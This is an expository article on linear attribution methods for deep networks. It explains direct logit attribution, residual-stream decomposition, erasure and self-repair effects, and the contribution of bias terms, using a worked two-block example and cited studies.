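# Linear Attribution in Deep Networks and the Role of Residual Connections

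## How networks compute, and what it means to attribute an output

Linear attribution is a family of interpretability methods that explain what a neural network did on one input. They split the network's output, a single number, into a sum of amounts and credit each amount to one part of the network, such as a layer, an attention head, or a single unit. Whether this split means anything depends on how the network combines its parts. Most deep networks since 2015 do much of this combining through residual connections, which add a block's input to its output.

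### Layers, units and gradients

A feedforward network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers and returns another, and a separate unit computes each number in the output. The unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. Training sets the weights and biases. The activation function has to be non-linear because a chain of linear functions is itself linear, so a hundred linear layers could be replaced by one.

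The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 above zero and 0 below, so a network whose hidden layers use only ReLUs is piecewise linear. Such a network is linear within each region of inputs, and its slope can change where a unit switches on or off. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a smoothed version, the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU, in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. It returns x times Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(−1) about −0.16, where ReLU gives 1 and 0. A GELU is not linear over any interval, and it usually gives a small negative output for a negative input.

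People can rarely interpret the weights of even tiny networks. The textbook chapter artint.info's *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* builds an interpretable one by hand for the rule "if x then y else z", with two hidden ReLU units: one is non-zero when x and y are both true, the other when x is false and z is true. Training the same architecture on the same rule gave about the same accuracy but quite different units, one of them positive in every case except when x is false and z is true. The chapter says it is difficult to explain why even this network works. Attribution is the narrower task of measuring how much each part contributed to the output on a given input, regardless of the part's general function.

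Image networks rely on convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, so each output number depends only on neighbouring positions. Engineers once designed the filter weights by hand, but training now finds them (artint.info, *8.4 Convolutional Neural Networks*). Each filter produces a map called a channel, which counts as one unit in attribution.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, represent a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) with one vector per position. Attention heads carry information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a head at position i as multiplying the vector at each position up to i by a learned matrix, then adding up the results in proportions that sum to 1. If these proportions are fixed, the head is linear in those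 vectors. But the head computes the proportions, called attention weights, by applying a softmax, which exponentiates a list of numbers and rescales them to sum to 1, to products of the same vectors.

Normalisation layers keep the numbers in a network within a manageable range. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and other language models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, computes its mean and variance from a batch of examples during training. At test time it uses stored values, so it becomes a linear rescaling with an offset.

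The last step of a classifier or language model is usually a linear map that outputs logits, which are raw scores for each class or each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others. Researchers therefore often explain the difference between two logits instead of a single logit.

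The gradient of an output with respect to an internal value is the rate at which the output changes when that value changes very slightly. Backpropagation computes gradients in two passes. The forward pass runs the network and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts at the output and works back towards the input, multiplying derivatives layer by layer using the chain rule. Training uses this procedure to compute gradients of the error with respect to the weights, while attribution methods use it to compute gradients of a logit with respect to the outputs of components.

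### The residual connection

A residual connection carries a block's input around the block and adds it to the block's output:

x_next = x + f(x)

Here x is the vector that arrives and f is the block, usually a short stack of layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced this form in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to address what they called the degradation problem. Beyond a certain depth, plain networks got worse as layers were added, even on the training data, so overfitting could not be the explanation. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the top prediction of an 18-layer plain network was wrong 27.94% of the time, compared with 28.54% for a 34-layer one. In principle this should not happen, because the deeper network could copy the shallower one and let its extra layers pass their input along unchanged.

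He et al. reasoned that it is hard to train a stack of non-linear layers to copy its input, and that pushing f towards zero should be easier. Adding residual connections, which needed no extra parameters, reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's error hardly changed (27.88%). They left open why depth hurt plain networks, but doubted that vanishing gradients were the cause, since these networks used batch normalisation and their gradients had healthy sizes.

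"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" found that layers in residual networks generally gave smaller responses than layers in plain ones, and that deeper residual networks had smaller responses. Each layer in a residual network makes only a small change to the signal that the skip connection carries past it.

In the 2015 design, a ReLU follows the addition, so the sum goes through a non-linearity at every block. Transformer blocks don't change the sum after the addition. The running sum, called the residual stream, starts as the vector for the input token, and each attention or feedforward block takes it as input and adds a vector to it. The logits are a linear function of the final sum, apart from one last normalisation in most models. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes residual connections as now a core design principle in both convolutional networks and transformers,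 and stresses that later layers receive both x and the block's output.

Some architectures use alternatives to the plain sum. Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams, and each block reads from and writes to them through gates, which are weights that depend on the input. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* that developers of frontier language models increasingly adopt hyper-connections. The researchers recommend a simplified version in which nothing mixes the streams between blocks, so the state at any depth is still the starting state plus a gated sum of block outputs. Attention Residuals, described in *Depth Memory* (2026), depart further from the plain sum by giving each layer a softmax-weighted average of the earlier layers' outputs, whereas an ordinary transformer gives them all the same weight.

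### The attribution question

Attributing a network's output on one input means determining how much of that output is due to each component. A component is any part of the network that receives credit, such as a block, a layer, an attention head or a unit. We can choose how finely to divide the network, and this choice greatly affects the size of the problem. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) divided a 50-layer residual network into 22,720 convolutional filters. They divided a vision transformer with twelve blocks into 82,944 components, each a single row of a weight matrix.

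Attribution can also credit things outside the network. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare component attribution with feature attribution, which credits parts of the input such as pixels or words, and data attribution, which credits training examples. They argue that all three rest on the same techniques, namely perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. Much of the theory of additive credit comes from work on input features, but the focus here is mainly on internal components. The network computes a late block's output from what the earlier blocks wrote, whereas it does not compute one pixel from another. Credit to a late block may therefore include some of an earlier block's effect, and giving both full credit may count that effect twice.

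The basic requirement on a linear split is additivity: the credits have to sum to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it for input features as

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

where φᵢ is the credit to feature i and x′ is a baseline, the reference input against which the method compares x. If the network outputs zero on the baseline, the credits sum to the output itself. The literature also knows this property as completeness, efficiency or local accuracy.

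Additivity is a weak requirement, since a method that assigns the whole output to one component and nothing to the rest would satisfy it. Sensible methods can also disagree, as Sarpong and Commey show with the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. They apply integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies each feature's average slope by how much that feature changed. From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. From the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second has changed. Both splits sum to 1, but they compare the input with different baselines, and the function itself gives no basis for preferring either.

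Shah and colleagues require component scores to do more than add up to the original output. After any set of components is removed, the scores of the remaining components, plus a constant, should approximate the new output. For N components, this gives one condition for each of the 2^N possible sets. Scores based on removing one component at a time can fail these conditions badly. For example, if the product x₁x₂ equals 1, setting either factor to zero lowers it by 1. Adding these separate effects predicts a drop of 2 when both factors are set to zero, but the actual drop is 1. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a sum is the wrong form for a network with many interactions, but they find that scores fitted to many random removals still predict the effects of new removals well.

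Experiments of this kind can intervene on a component in two basic ways. Removing a component means setting its output to zero (Shah and colleagues zero its weights). Activation patching means replacing its value with the value it took on another input. Both methods then recompute everything after the component, and the change in the output is the component's total effect. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". They copy the output of one feedforward block from the Paris run into the Rome run, and the prediction changes from "Italy" to "France".

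Residual connections make removal easy to define, since x still passes through when a block outputs zero. In a plain chain, a layer that outputs zero cuts off everything before it. Shah and colleagues warn that ablation, the usual word for such removal, does not strictly remove a component. It shifts the values inside the network away from those it normally produces, and the measured change includes the later layers' response to that shift. Patching in a value from a second, real input reduces this problem, but the result is then relative to that input. Some researchers instead substitute the component's average over many inputs.

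The effect of an intervention need not be a share of the output. *AtP* (2024), a paper on tracing the behaviour of language models to their components, defines a component's contribution as the expected effect, in absolute value, of patching in its value from a reference prompt. This measure can rank components by importance, but it cannot in general split the output into contributions that sum to it, because some components raise the output and others lower it, and the absolute value removes the sign.

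### A two-block example

The difficulty appears even in a network small enough to check by hand. Its residual stream is a single number, it has two blocks with one ReLU unit each, and its input is x₀ = 1.

Block 1 adds ReLU(2x₀ − 1) = ReLU(1) = 1, so x₁ = 1 + 1 = 2.

Block 2 adds −0.5 ReLU(x₁ − 1.5) = −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, so x₂ = 2 − 0.25 = 1.75.

The output is y = 2x₂ = 3.5.

Both additions and the final doubling are linear. The only non-linear steps are the two ReLUs, which sit inside the blocks, off the path that carries the running sum. Block 2 lowers the output by an amount that depends on x₁, half of which came from block 1. Three standard calculations of how much of the 3.5 is due to block 1 give 2 (the amount it added, doubled), 1.5 (the fall in y when it is removed) and 1 (its value times the gradient).

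## Direct contributions: the output as a sum over components

In the two-block example, block 1's credit of 2 is its direct contribution. A component's direct contribution is what its output adds to the final result through residual connections alone, without passing through any later block. Computing direct contributions takes one forward pass and no gradients. In a network with the right layout, they sum exactly to the output.

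### The unrolled sum

Suppose each block adds its output to the running sum and nothing else changes that sum. Write f₁ for the vector that block 1 outputs on the input at hand, f₂ for the output of block 2, and so on. Then

x₁ = x₀ + f₁

x₂ = x₁ + f₂ = x₀ + f₁ + f₂

and after L blocks

x_L = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived this equation while studying how signals travel through very deep residual networks. They contrasted it with a plain network, whose last vector is (ignoring ReLUs and normalisation) the input multiplied by one weight matrix after another. Unlike that product, the sum has a separate term for each block.

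The output is usually a linear readout of the last vector, y = w·x_L + b, where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The readout of a sum is the sum of the readouts, so

y = w·x₀ + w·f₁ + w·f₂ + … + w·f_L + b

Each block's contribution is now a single number, w·f, and the derivation is exact. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score other models' answers, uses this to test its own code by checking that the contributions and b sum to the model's score to floating-point precision.

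When y is a logit, researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives the current form for language models. The vector w is the row of the final weight matrix that produces one token's logit, and the analyst takes its dot product with the output of every attention layer and every feedforward block (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron). Most models also normalise the final sum, and analysts fix the scale of that step at its observed value so that every term is divided by the same number. The network is still non-linear in its input, because f₂ is a non-linear function of x₁.

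The equation rests on two conditions, which He and colleagues state. The first is that the residual connection is an identity, so x reaches the addition unchanged. They also consider a connection that multiplies x by a number λ. The final vector is still a sum, but each block's output is multiplied by all the later λs. They worried about this because such products can explode or vanish during training. Attribution still works with a fixed factor or a fixed matrix, as long as the analyst includes it in the calculation. If a gate depends on the input, the split holds only with the gate frozen at its observed value. Even standard residual networks break the first condition in a few places. The ImageNet versions have three blocks where the vector changes size and the connection is not an identity.

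The second condition is that nothing non-linear follows the addition. The 2015 design of He and colleagues violates it by applying a ReLU after the addition in every block. If x is 1 and the block adds −3, the sum is −2, but the next block receives 0 from the ReLU, and no term in the equation accounts for the difference. In 2016 He and colleagues moved the normalisation and the ReLU inside the branch, before the weights, and called the result a pre-activation block. Transformers have the same layout, which is why most work on direct contributions concerns transformers.

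### Heads, source tokens and units

Some of the steps inside a block are linear too, and they allow a finer split. An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, and each head's output is a weighted sum over positions. The direct contribution of position i through head h is therefore

w·(αᵢ W_h zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the vector at position i, W_h is the head's matrix and αᵢ is the attention weight. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two tokens, and the readouts of their transformed vectors are 2 and −1. The tokens then contribute 1.4 and −0.3 through this head, and the head contributes 1.1. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* adds such terms over whole stretches of a prompt, to compare how much two sources of input each contribute to the logit of the next token.

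The split over source tokens is exact, but credit to position i is not necessarily credit to the word at that position, because by a late layer zᵢ also contains information from other positions. A token also gets no credit for its influence on the attention weights, so a word that caused a head to attend elsewhere can matter a great deal and still receive a contribution near zero.

Feedforward blocks split into their units. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) writes the output of unit u as a_u times c_u, where a_u is the unit's activation and c_u is a fixed vector, the unit's column in the block's second weight matrix. The unit's direct contribution to a logit is then a_u times the readout of c_u. Attention heads split into channels in the same way. The 12-layer language model that Oskin trained, which follows the GPT-2 small design, has 46,080 units and channels in total.

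Most of what these components contribute cancels. For a typical confident prediction in Oskin's model, the contributions against the predicted token add up to about twenty times the net result. The median across the eighteen models in the study is seven times. The number of components responsible for a prediction therefore depends on how they are counted. Ranked from the largest contribution down, the first 53 components add up to 90% of the net, but reaching 90% of the total in absolute value takes 23,971. Oskin argues for the smaller count. Removal experiments lend it some support, since removing the top 128 components changes nearly every prediction, while removing random components changes at most 5% of them. But if the opposing contributions are twenty times the net, the positive ones must be about twenty-one times the net, so the 53 components account for only about 4% of the positive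 total. The rest comes from thousands of smaller positive contributions, which are offset by thousands of negative ones.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

In the running example, the readout doubles the final sum, so the input contributes 2 × 1 = 2, block 1 contributes 2 × 1 = 2, and block 2 contributes 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5. These contributions sum to the output, 3.5.

If we remove block 1, the running sum stays at x₁ = 1, so block 2 adds −0.5 × ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 0 and y = 2. The output falls from 3.5 to 2, so the total effect of block 1 is 1.5. This is the sum of its direct contribution of 2 and an indirect effect of −0.5 through block 2, which lowers the output by 0.5 when block 1 is present and adds nothing when it is removed.

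McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take the definitions of these effects from causal inference, and each corresponds to an intervention that one can run:

- For the total effect, recompute everything after the component, as above. The change in y is −1.5.
- For the direct effect, change the component's output but hold every other component at its original value. Block 2 keeps adding −0.25, so y = 2 × (1 + 0 − 0.25) = 1.5, a change of −2.
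- For the indirect effect, leave the component alone and give the later components the values they would take after the change. Block 2 adds 0 while block 1 still adds 1, so y = 4, a change of +0.5.

The direct and indirect changes sum to the total change here because the readout is linear, but in causal models generally they need not do so. The direct effect also depends on the replacement value. Replacing the component's output with zero gives the negative of its direct contribution. Replacing it with the component's output on another input gives the difference between the two readouts.

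| Component | Direct contribution | Fall in output when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 3.5 |
| Block 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Block 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The two columns match for block 2 because nothing comes after it. They differ most for the input, since setting x₀ to zero also makes the outputs of both blocks zero. Only the direct contributions sum to the output of 3.5. The total effects sum to 4.5 because part of block 1's effect is also an effect of the input, so the right-hand column includes it twice.

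In a language model, the prediction comes from the running sum at the last position, so only components at that position can affect it directly. A component at an earlier position affects the prediction only if an attention head carries its output to the last position. Its direct contribution is therefore zero, even if the prediction depends heavily on it.

### The image encoder of CLIP

The best-known use of this decomposition outside language is on CLIP, a class of models that pair an image encoder with a text encoder. Training brings the vector for an image close to the vector for its caption. To classify a photograph, we compare its vector with the vectors for phrases such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and pick the closest. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) wrote the image vector as a sum over layers, heads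 and image patches for three versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. The output is a vector instead of a single number, but its similarity to any given phrase is again a readout of that sum.

To find out which terms matter, they replaced each component's contribution with its average over the ImageNet validation images. They made the replacement only in the final sum, and later layers still received the original outputs, so the experiment measures only direct effects. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs at once reduced ImageNet accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in the smallest model, from 75.3% to 74.1% in the middle one, and from 78.0% to 76.3% in the largest. Replacing all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but replacing those four as well reduced accuracy drastically.

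A further test on the middle model supports the same conclusion. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced everything outside the last four attention layers with averages and reduced each remaining head's output to 60 directions, each matched to a text description. Accuracy was still 72.8%. Some heads had recognisable specialities, such as colours, counting or geographical locations.

So late attention layers carry nearly all of the direct effect in these models, and MLPs carry almost none. The experiment has two limits. Replacing a contribution with its average removes only the part that varies between images, so a component that adds the same large vector to every image would appear to do nothing. That seems right for classification, because a constant cannot distinguish one image from another. The more serious limit, which Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experiment leaves out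 indirect effects. An MLP can have almost no direct effect and still produce output that later attention layers depend on. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) measures the effects that individual MLP units have through later components in a 12-layer CLIP model. Removing these effects shows that units in the fairly late MLP layers matter for classification, although each unit has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

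There is also no reason to expect the same division between components in other models. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, suppressed what attention brings in from other positions in a GPT-style language model, starting from different depths. The later they started, the less the predictions generally changed. This suggests that late attention is less decisive in that model, although the result is not directly comparable with the CLIP numbers because it measures total effects.

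### Erasure

Direct contributions mislead most plainly when a later component removes what an earlier one added. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023) found a case of this in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model. They followed the output of L0H2, an attention head in the first layer, through the running sum. They measured how much of that output remained with the projection ratio, a·b / |b|², where b is the head's output and a is the running sum at some later point. The ratio gives the proportion of b that is present in a.

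The ratio rises to about 1 when L0H2 adds its output and stays there through the second layer. It drops to about 0 after the third layer's attention heads. Dao and colleagues saw this consistently over 300 text samples. Six heads in the third layer cancel about nine tenths of what L0H2 added, as the ratios for their outputs add up to a median of −0.903.

That could be a coincidence if the six heads' outputs always point in roughly the opposite direction, whatever L0H2 does. To test this, Dao and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that third-layer heads transform and pass on, but left it in place for every other part of the model. The erasure disappeared and most of L0H2's output stayed in the running sum, so the erasure is a response to L0H2.

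Direct logit attribution ignores all of this and multiplies the head's output by the readout weights as if that output had reached the end intact. Dao and colleagues searched for prompts where the result would look meaningful, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". L0H2 has a sizeable direct contribution to the gap between "bottom" and the runner-up, "top", but this contribution hardly changed when they gave the head unrelated text of the same length. The heads with the highest contributions on these prompts reacted strongly to the same swap. L0H2 seems to carry information about position, and its output happens to line up with the readout for certain words. An analyst who looked only at its direct contribution might conclude instead that the head helps to complete the contrast.

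To estimate how common the problem is beyond four prompts chosen to mislead, Dao and colleagues compared direct contributions at roughly 30,000 positions in ordinary training text. The correlation between L0H2's contribution and the summed contribution of the six erasing heads was only −0.159, whereas perfect erasure would give −1. But the six heads also have other functions, so Dao and colleagues isolated the part of the heads' output that depends on L0H2. For that part, the correlation was −0.716.

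The decomposition still sums to the correct output in such a case, because the erasing heads receive negative credits that offset the positive credit to L0H2. The error comes from interpreting one of those credits alone. It is more likely for early components because more layers follow them.

### Self-repair

Removing a component with a large direct contribution sometimes barely changes the output. McGrath and colleagues tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the predicted token's logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, since later components might also lose an input they needed. In one example, when they removed the output of attention layer 18, the direct contribution of attention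 layer 20 to the predicted token rose, and some late MLPs that had been lowering the token's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, such changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and which researchers had suspected was the cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested for the effect by removing single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the gap between the actual change in the logit and the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers, but it was incomplete and very noisy. On some tokens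 later components made up for almost none of the loss, and on others the logit rose above its original value. Part of the repair came from a small number of MLP units, which differed from prompt to prompt, that had been counteracting the head's contribution and did so less once it was removed. For one head they studied closely, no unit was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

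The direct contributions of several components add up to the exact amount a logit would fall if removing those components changed nothing else. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 strongest components and reran the model, the logit fell by only 42 to 50% of that amount.

Two mechanisms could produce such results. McGrath and colleagues describe them with a toy model, y = x + f, in which f is a later component. In the erasure version, f equals −x, so the output is zero with or without x. In the self-repair version, f is zero while x has its normal value and supplies the missing amount when x is removed. In both versions, x has a large direct contribution and no total effect, but the later component is active in the intact network only in the erasure version.

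Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) designed an experiment to tell these apart in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite answer. The researchers first identified a core of one or two units in each model. Replacing these units' values with those from the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict.

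They then weakened the core by degrees instead of deleting it. Their dose λ is +1 when the core has its own value, −1 when it has its value from the partner statement, and 0 halfway between. At each dose they measured how much a later component r supported the verdict, by swapping that component's value too and recording how much the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. A backup that switches on in an emergency should stay flat over the first doses and then rise. The measurements lay close to a straight line instead:

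E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here E_r is the support from component r, own_r is its support at the halfway dose, and γ_r is a fixed slope. For one unit in Llama, the fitted line is −0.015 − 0.032λ. The unit lowers the margin by 0.047 in the intact model (λ = 1) and raises it by 0.017 when the core is fully swapped (λ = −1). The unit follows the same linear response to the core throughout, though the change of sign could be mistaken for a backup that switches on after the swap.

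Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes "counterweights" and the 16 with positive slopes "relays", because they pass on the core's signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. In GPT-2 Small, on a name-completion task where researchers had earlier reported backup heads, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the fitted line, and all seven were counterweights.

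Block 2 of the running example behaves the same way. If block 1 adds d instead of 1, block 2 changes the output by 0.5 − d when d is above 0.5, and by nothing otherwise. At d = 1, block 2 already subtracts 0.5 from the output, and removing block 1 ends that subtraction.

The experiment also bears on the final normalisation. Removing a component usually shrinks the running sum, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains, which can look like repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate this rescaling at around 30% of a head's direct effect. But rescaling multiplies all contributions by the same positive number, so it cannot explain why many of the counterweights switched from opposition to support. Ahmad and colleagues measured the scale in three of the four models and found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components they checked. They do not extend this result to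 deletions, because swapping in a value from the partner statement need not shrink the sum, so the two estimates don't conflict.

Ahmad and colleagues tested one task at one position, and they picked components whose weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is probably weak evidence about other components. The response also stops being linear beyond full inversion, where it levels off. Within those limits, their result changes how to read a small total effect. For most of the components they tested, later components were already offsetting part of each one's contribution in the intact network, so the direct contribution alone overstates what the component achieved. If the later components had switched on only after a removal, the small effect would reflect a damaged network, and the direct contribution would be the better guide to the intact one.

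### The narrower question

Direct contributions correctly identify which components put the output into the final sum, but they don't show everything the output depended on. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) therefore uses them alongside interventions to trace how language models pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. Interventions locate the source of each step, and direct contributions then identify which heads put the chosen label's logit into the sum. In a Qwen model, 14 heads account for half of the direct swing in the margin between two labels, and 46 account for 80%; in SmolLM3, the figures are 8 and 45. Direct contributions assign all the credit to the last component to add something, even if it only passed on an earlier component's result.

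The work on self-repair depends on direct contributions. Because the output is a sum, a logit can change only if some component's direct contribution changes or the final normalisation does. McGrath and colleagues located the compensating layers by comparing direct contributions before and after each removal. The total effect alone would have shown only that something had compensated for the removal.

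For some purposes, measuring direct contributions alone is useful in practice. Gandelsman and colleagues used CLIP to tell waterbirds from landbirds in a dataset that pairs many birds with the wrong background, where models tend to classify by the background. They replaced the direct contributions of heads that specialise in locations with averages. This left the rest of the computation unchanged, including the inputs to later layers, so erasure and self-repair could not interfere with the edit. In the middle-sized model, accuracy on the worst-affected group of images rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts. The gain in the largest model was much smaller, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

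## Locally linear maps: gradients, biases and frozen non-linearities

Direct contributions leave out what later blocks do with a component's output. Another family of methods follows that output through the later blocks. These methods rely on the fact that, on any one input, a ReLU network gives the same result as a single matrix multiplication plus a constant.

### One affine function for each on/off pattern

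On a given input, a ReLU in effect multiplies by 1 or by 0. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping into the Black Box*, uses this to write a plain chain of layers as a product of matrices:

M(x) = G_L W_L … G₂ W₂ G₁ W₁ x

Each W is a layer's weight matrix, with the biases included as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. Each G is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros indicating which of the layer's units are on. The network is non-linear because the G matrices depend on x. If we hold them at their observed values, the product is one fixed matrix, and the output is an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant).

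This formula has no residual connection. If a block has one and computes x + V G W x, where V is the block's second weight matrix, it multiplies its input by I + V G W, where I is the identity matrix, and this matrix is also fixed once G is fixed. The network therefore computes an affine function on a given input with or without residual connections, though they change which function it is.

In the running example, both ReLUs are on at x₀ = 1, so we can drop them and simplify:

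x₁ = x₀ + (2x₀ − 1) = 3x₀ − 1

x₂ = x₁ − 0.5(x₁ − 1.5) = 0.5x₁ + 0.75

y = 2x₂ = x₁ + 1.5 = 3x₀ + 0.5

At x₀ = 1 this gives 3.5, as before. The formula holds as long as both units are on, which happens when x₀ is above 5/6. Between 1/2 and 5/6 only block 1 is on, and y = 6x₀ − 2. Below 1/2 both are off, and y = 2x₀. Within its region, each formula also correctly predicts how the output changes with the input. Outside that region, the prediction can be very inaccurate. For example, at x₀ = 0.6 the first formula gives 2.3, but the network's output is 1.6.

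### Gradient times activation

If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling its input doubles its output. In general f(kx) = k f(x) for any positive k, and differentiating both sides with respect to k at k = 1 shows that f(x) equals the sum of each input times its slope. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, extend this to networks with biases by treating each bias as one more input:

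f(x) = Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ

In the example, the input contributes 1 × 3 = 3. Block 1's bias is −1 and the output's slope with respect to it is 1, so it contributes −1. The network multiplies the output of block 2's unit by −0.5 and then by 2, so the slope for block 2's bias is −1. That bias is −1.5, so it contributes +1.5. The three contributions sum to 3.5.

The same split works at any depth. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, multiplies the values at one layer by their slopes and adds the contributions of all later biases, which gives L + 1 exact decompositions for a network with L layers. The running example has three:

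| Depth of the split | Input | Block 1 | Block 2 | Later biases | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the input | 3 | – | – | −1 + 1.5 | 3.5 |
| After block 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| After block 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | none | 3.5 |

The last row contains the direct contributions, which are gradient times activation computed at the end, where no non-linearity remains. In the row above, block 1 has a credit of 1 because it added 1 to the running sum, and each unit of that sum raises the output by 2 directly and lowers it by 1 through block 2.

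The total effect of block 1 is 1.5, halfway between the two credits. Removing the block lowers x₁ from 2 to 1. Over the first half of that distance, the output falls at a rate of 1. The gradient at x₁ = 2 reflects only this rate. Block 2 switches off at x₁ = 1.5, and the output then falls at a rate of 2, so the total fall is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

A decomposition into gradient times activation is exact only if all the activations come from the same depth and the later biases are included. Adding up gradient times activation for every component therefore does not generally give the output. Here the credits of the input, block 1 and block 2 would be 3, 1 and −0.5, which sum to the output of 3.5 only by coincidence. At x₀ = 2 they are 6, 3 and −3.5, which sum to 5.5, while the output is 6.5.

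### How much the biases contribute

A bias is constant, but its contribution varies with the input. If its unit is off, the bias contributes nothing. Otherwise, its contribution depends on which later units are on.

These contributions can be very large. Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, wrote the class scores of image classifiers as Fx + r, where F is the matrix for the input image x and r collects the bias contributions. Most of the score came from r, although they had expected r to be small, as it is in networks that enlarge images, and F to resemble a template of the object. Averaged over 100 ImageNet images, r's share of the score was 78.5% in AlexNet, 85.5% in VGG-19, 81.1% in ResNet-152, 91.6% in Inception v3 and 95.0% in DenseNet-161. AlexNet and VGG-19 have no residual connections and ResNet-152 has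 them throughout, so the connections evidently don't remove the dependence on biases. The paper also suggests that the share rises with a network's accuracy, but the results in its appendix show that pattern only within the VGG and SqueezeNet families.

For sequential networks, r splits further into one amount per layer, found by multiplying the biases of that layer's active units through all the later matrices. In VGG-19, most of the score came from the first two layers, whose contributions varied widely between images, and from the three layers just before the fully connected ones. Other VGG networks showed the same two peaks. When the networks were trained with batch normalisation, the contributions moved deeper and formed one main peak just before the fully connected layers, but the overall share in VGG-19 hardly changed (85.8%).

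Bias terms can make up a large share of one class's score without affecting the decision, which depends only on differences between scores. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) looked instead at the gap between the top two classes' scores. In some of its models, including ones trained with batch normalisation, bias terms made up most of that gap too.

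We also can't infer much from the size of the share about what would happen without the biases. Grabska-Barwińska set the biases of more than 20 ImageNet classifiers to zero. Performance collapsed in most of the networks, but VGG-16 and VGG-19 lost at most 1% of theirs. The networks that collapsed all used batch normalisation, which adds offsets of its own, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that such offsets are often much larger than the ordinary biases. In VGG-19, biases supply 85.5% of the score, yet removing them barely affects accuracy. These two results come from studies that used separately obtained copies of the network, so the comparison is rough. But both could hold for a single copy, because zeroing the biases also changes which units are on, and accuracy depends on the order of the scores, not their size.

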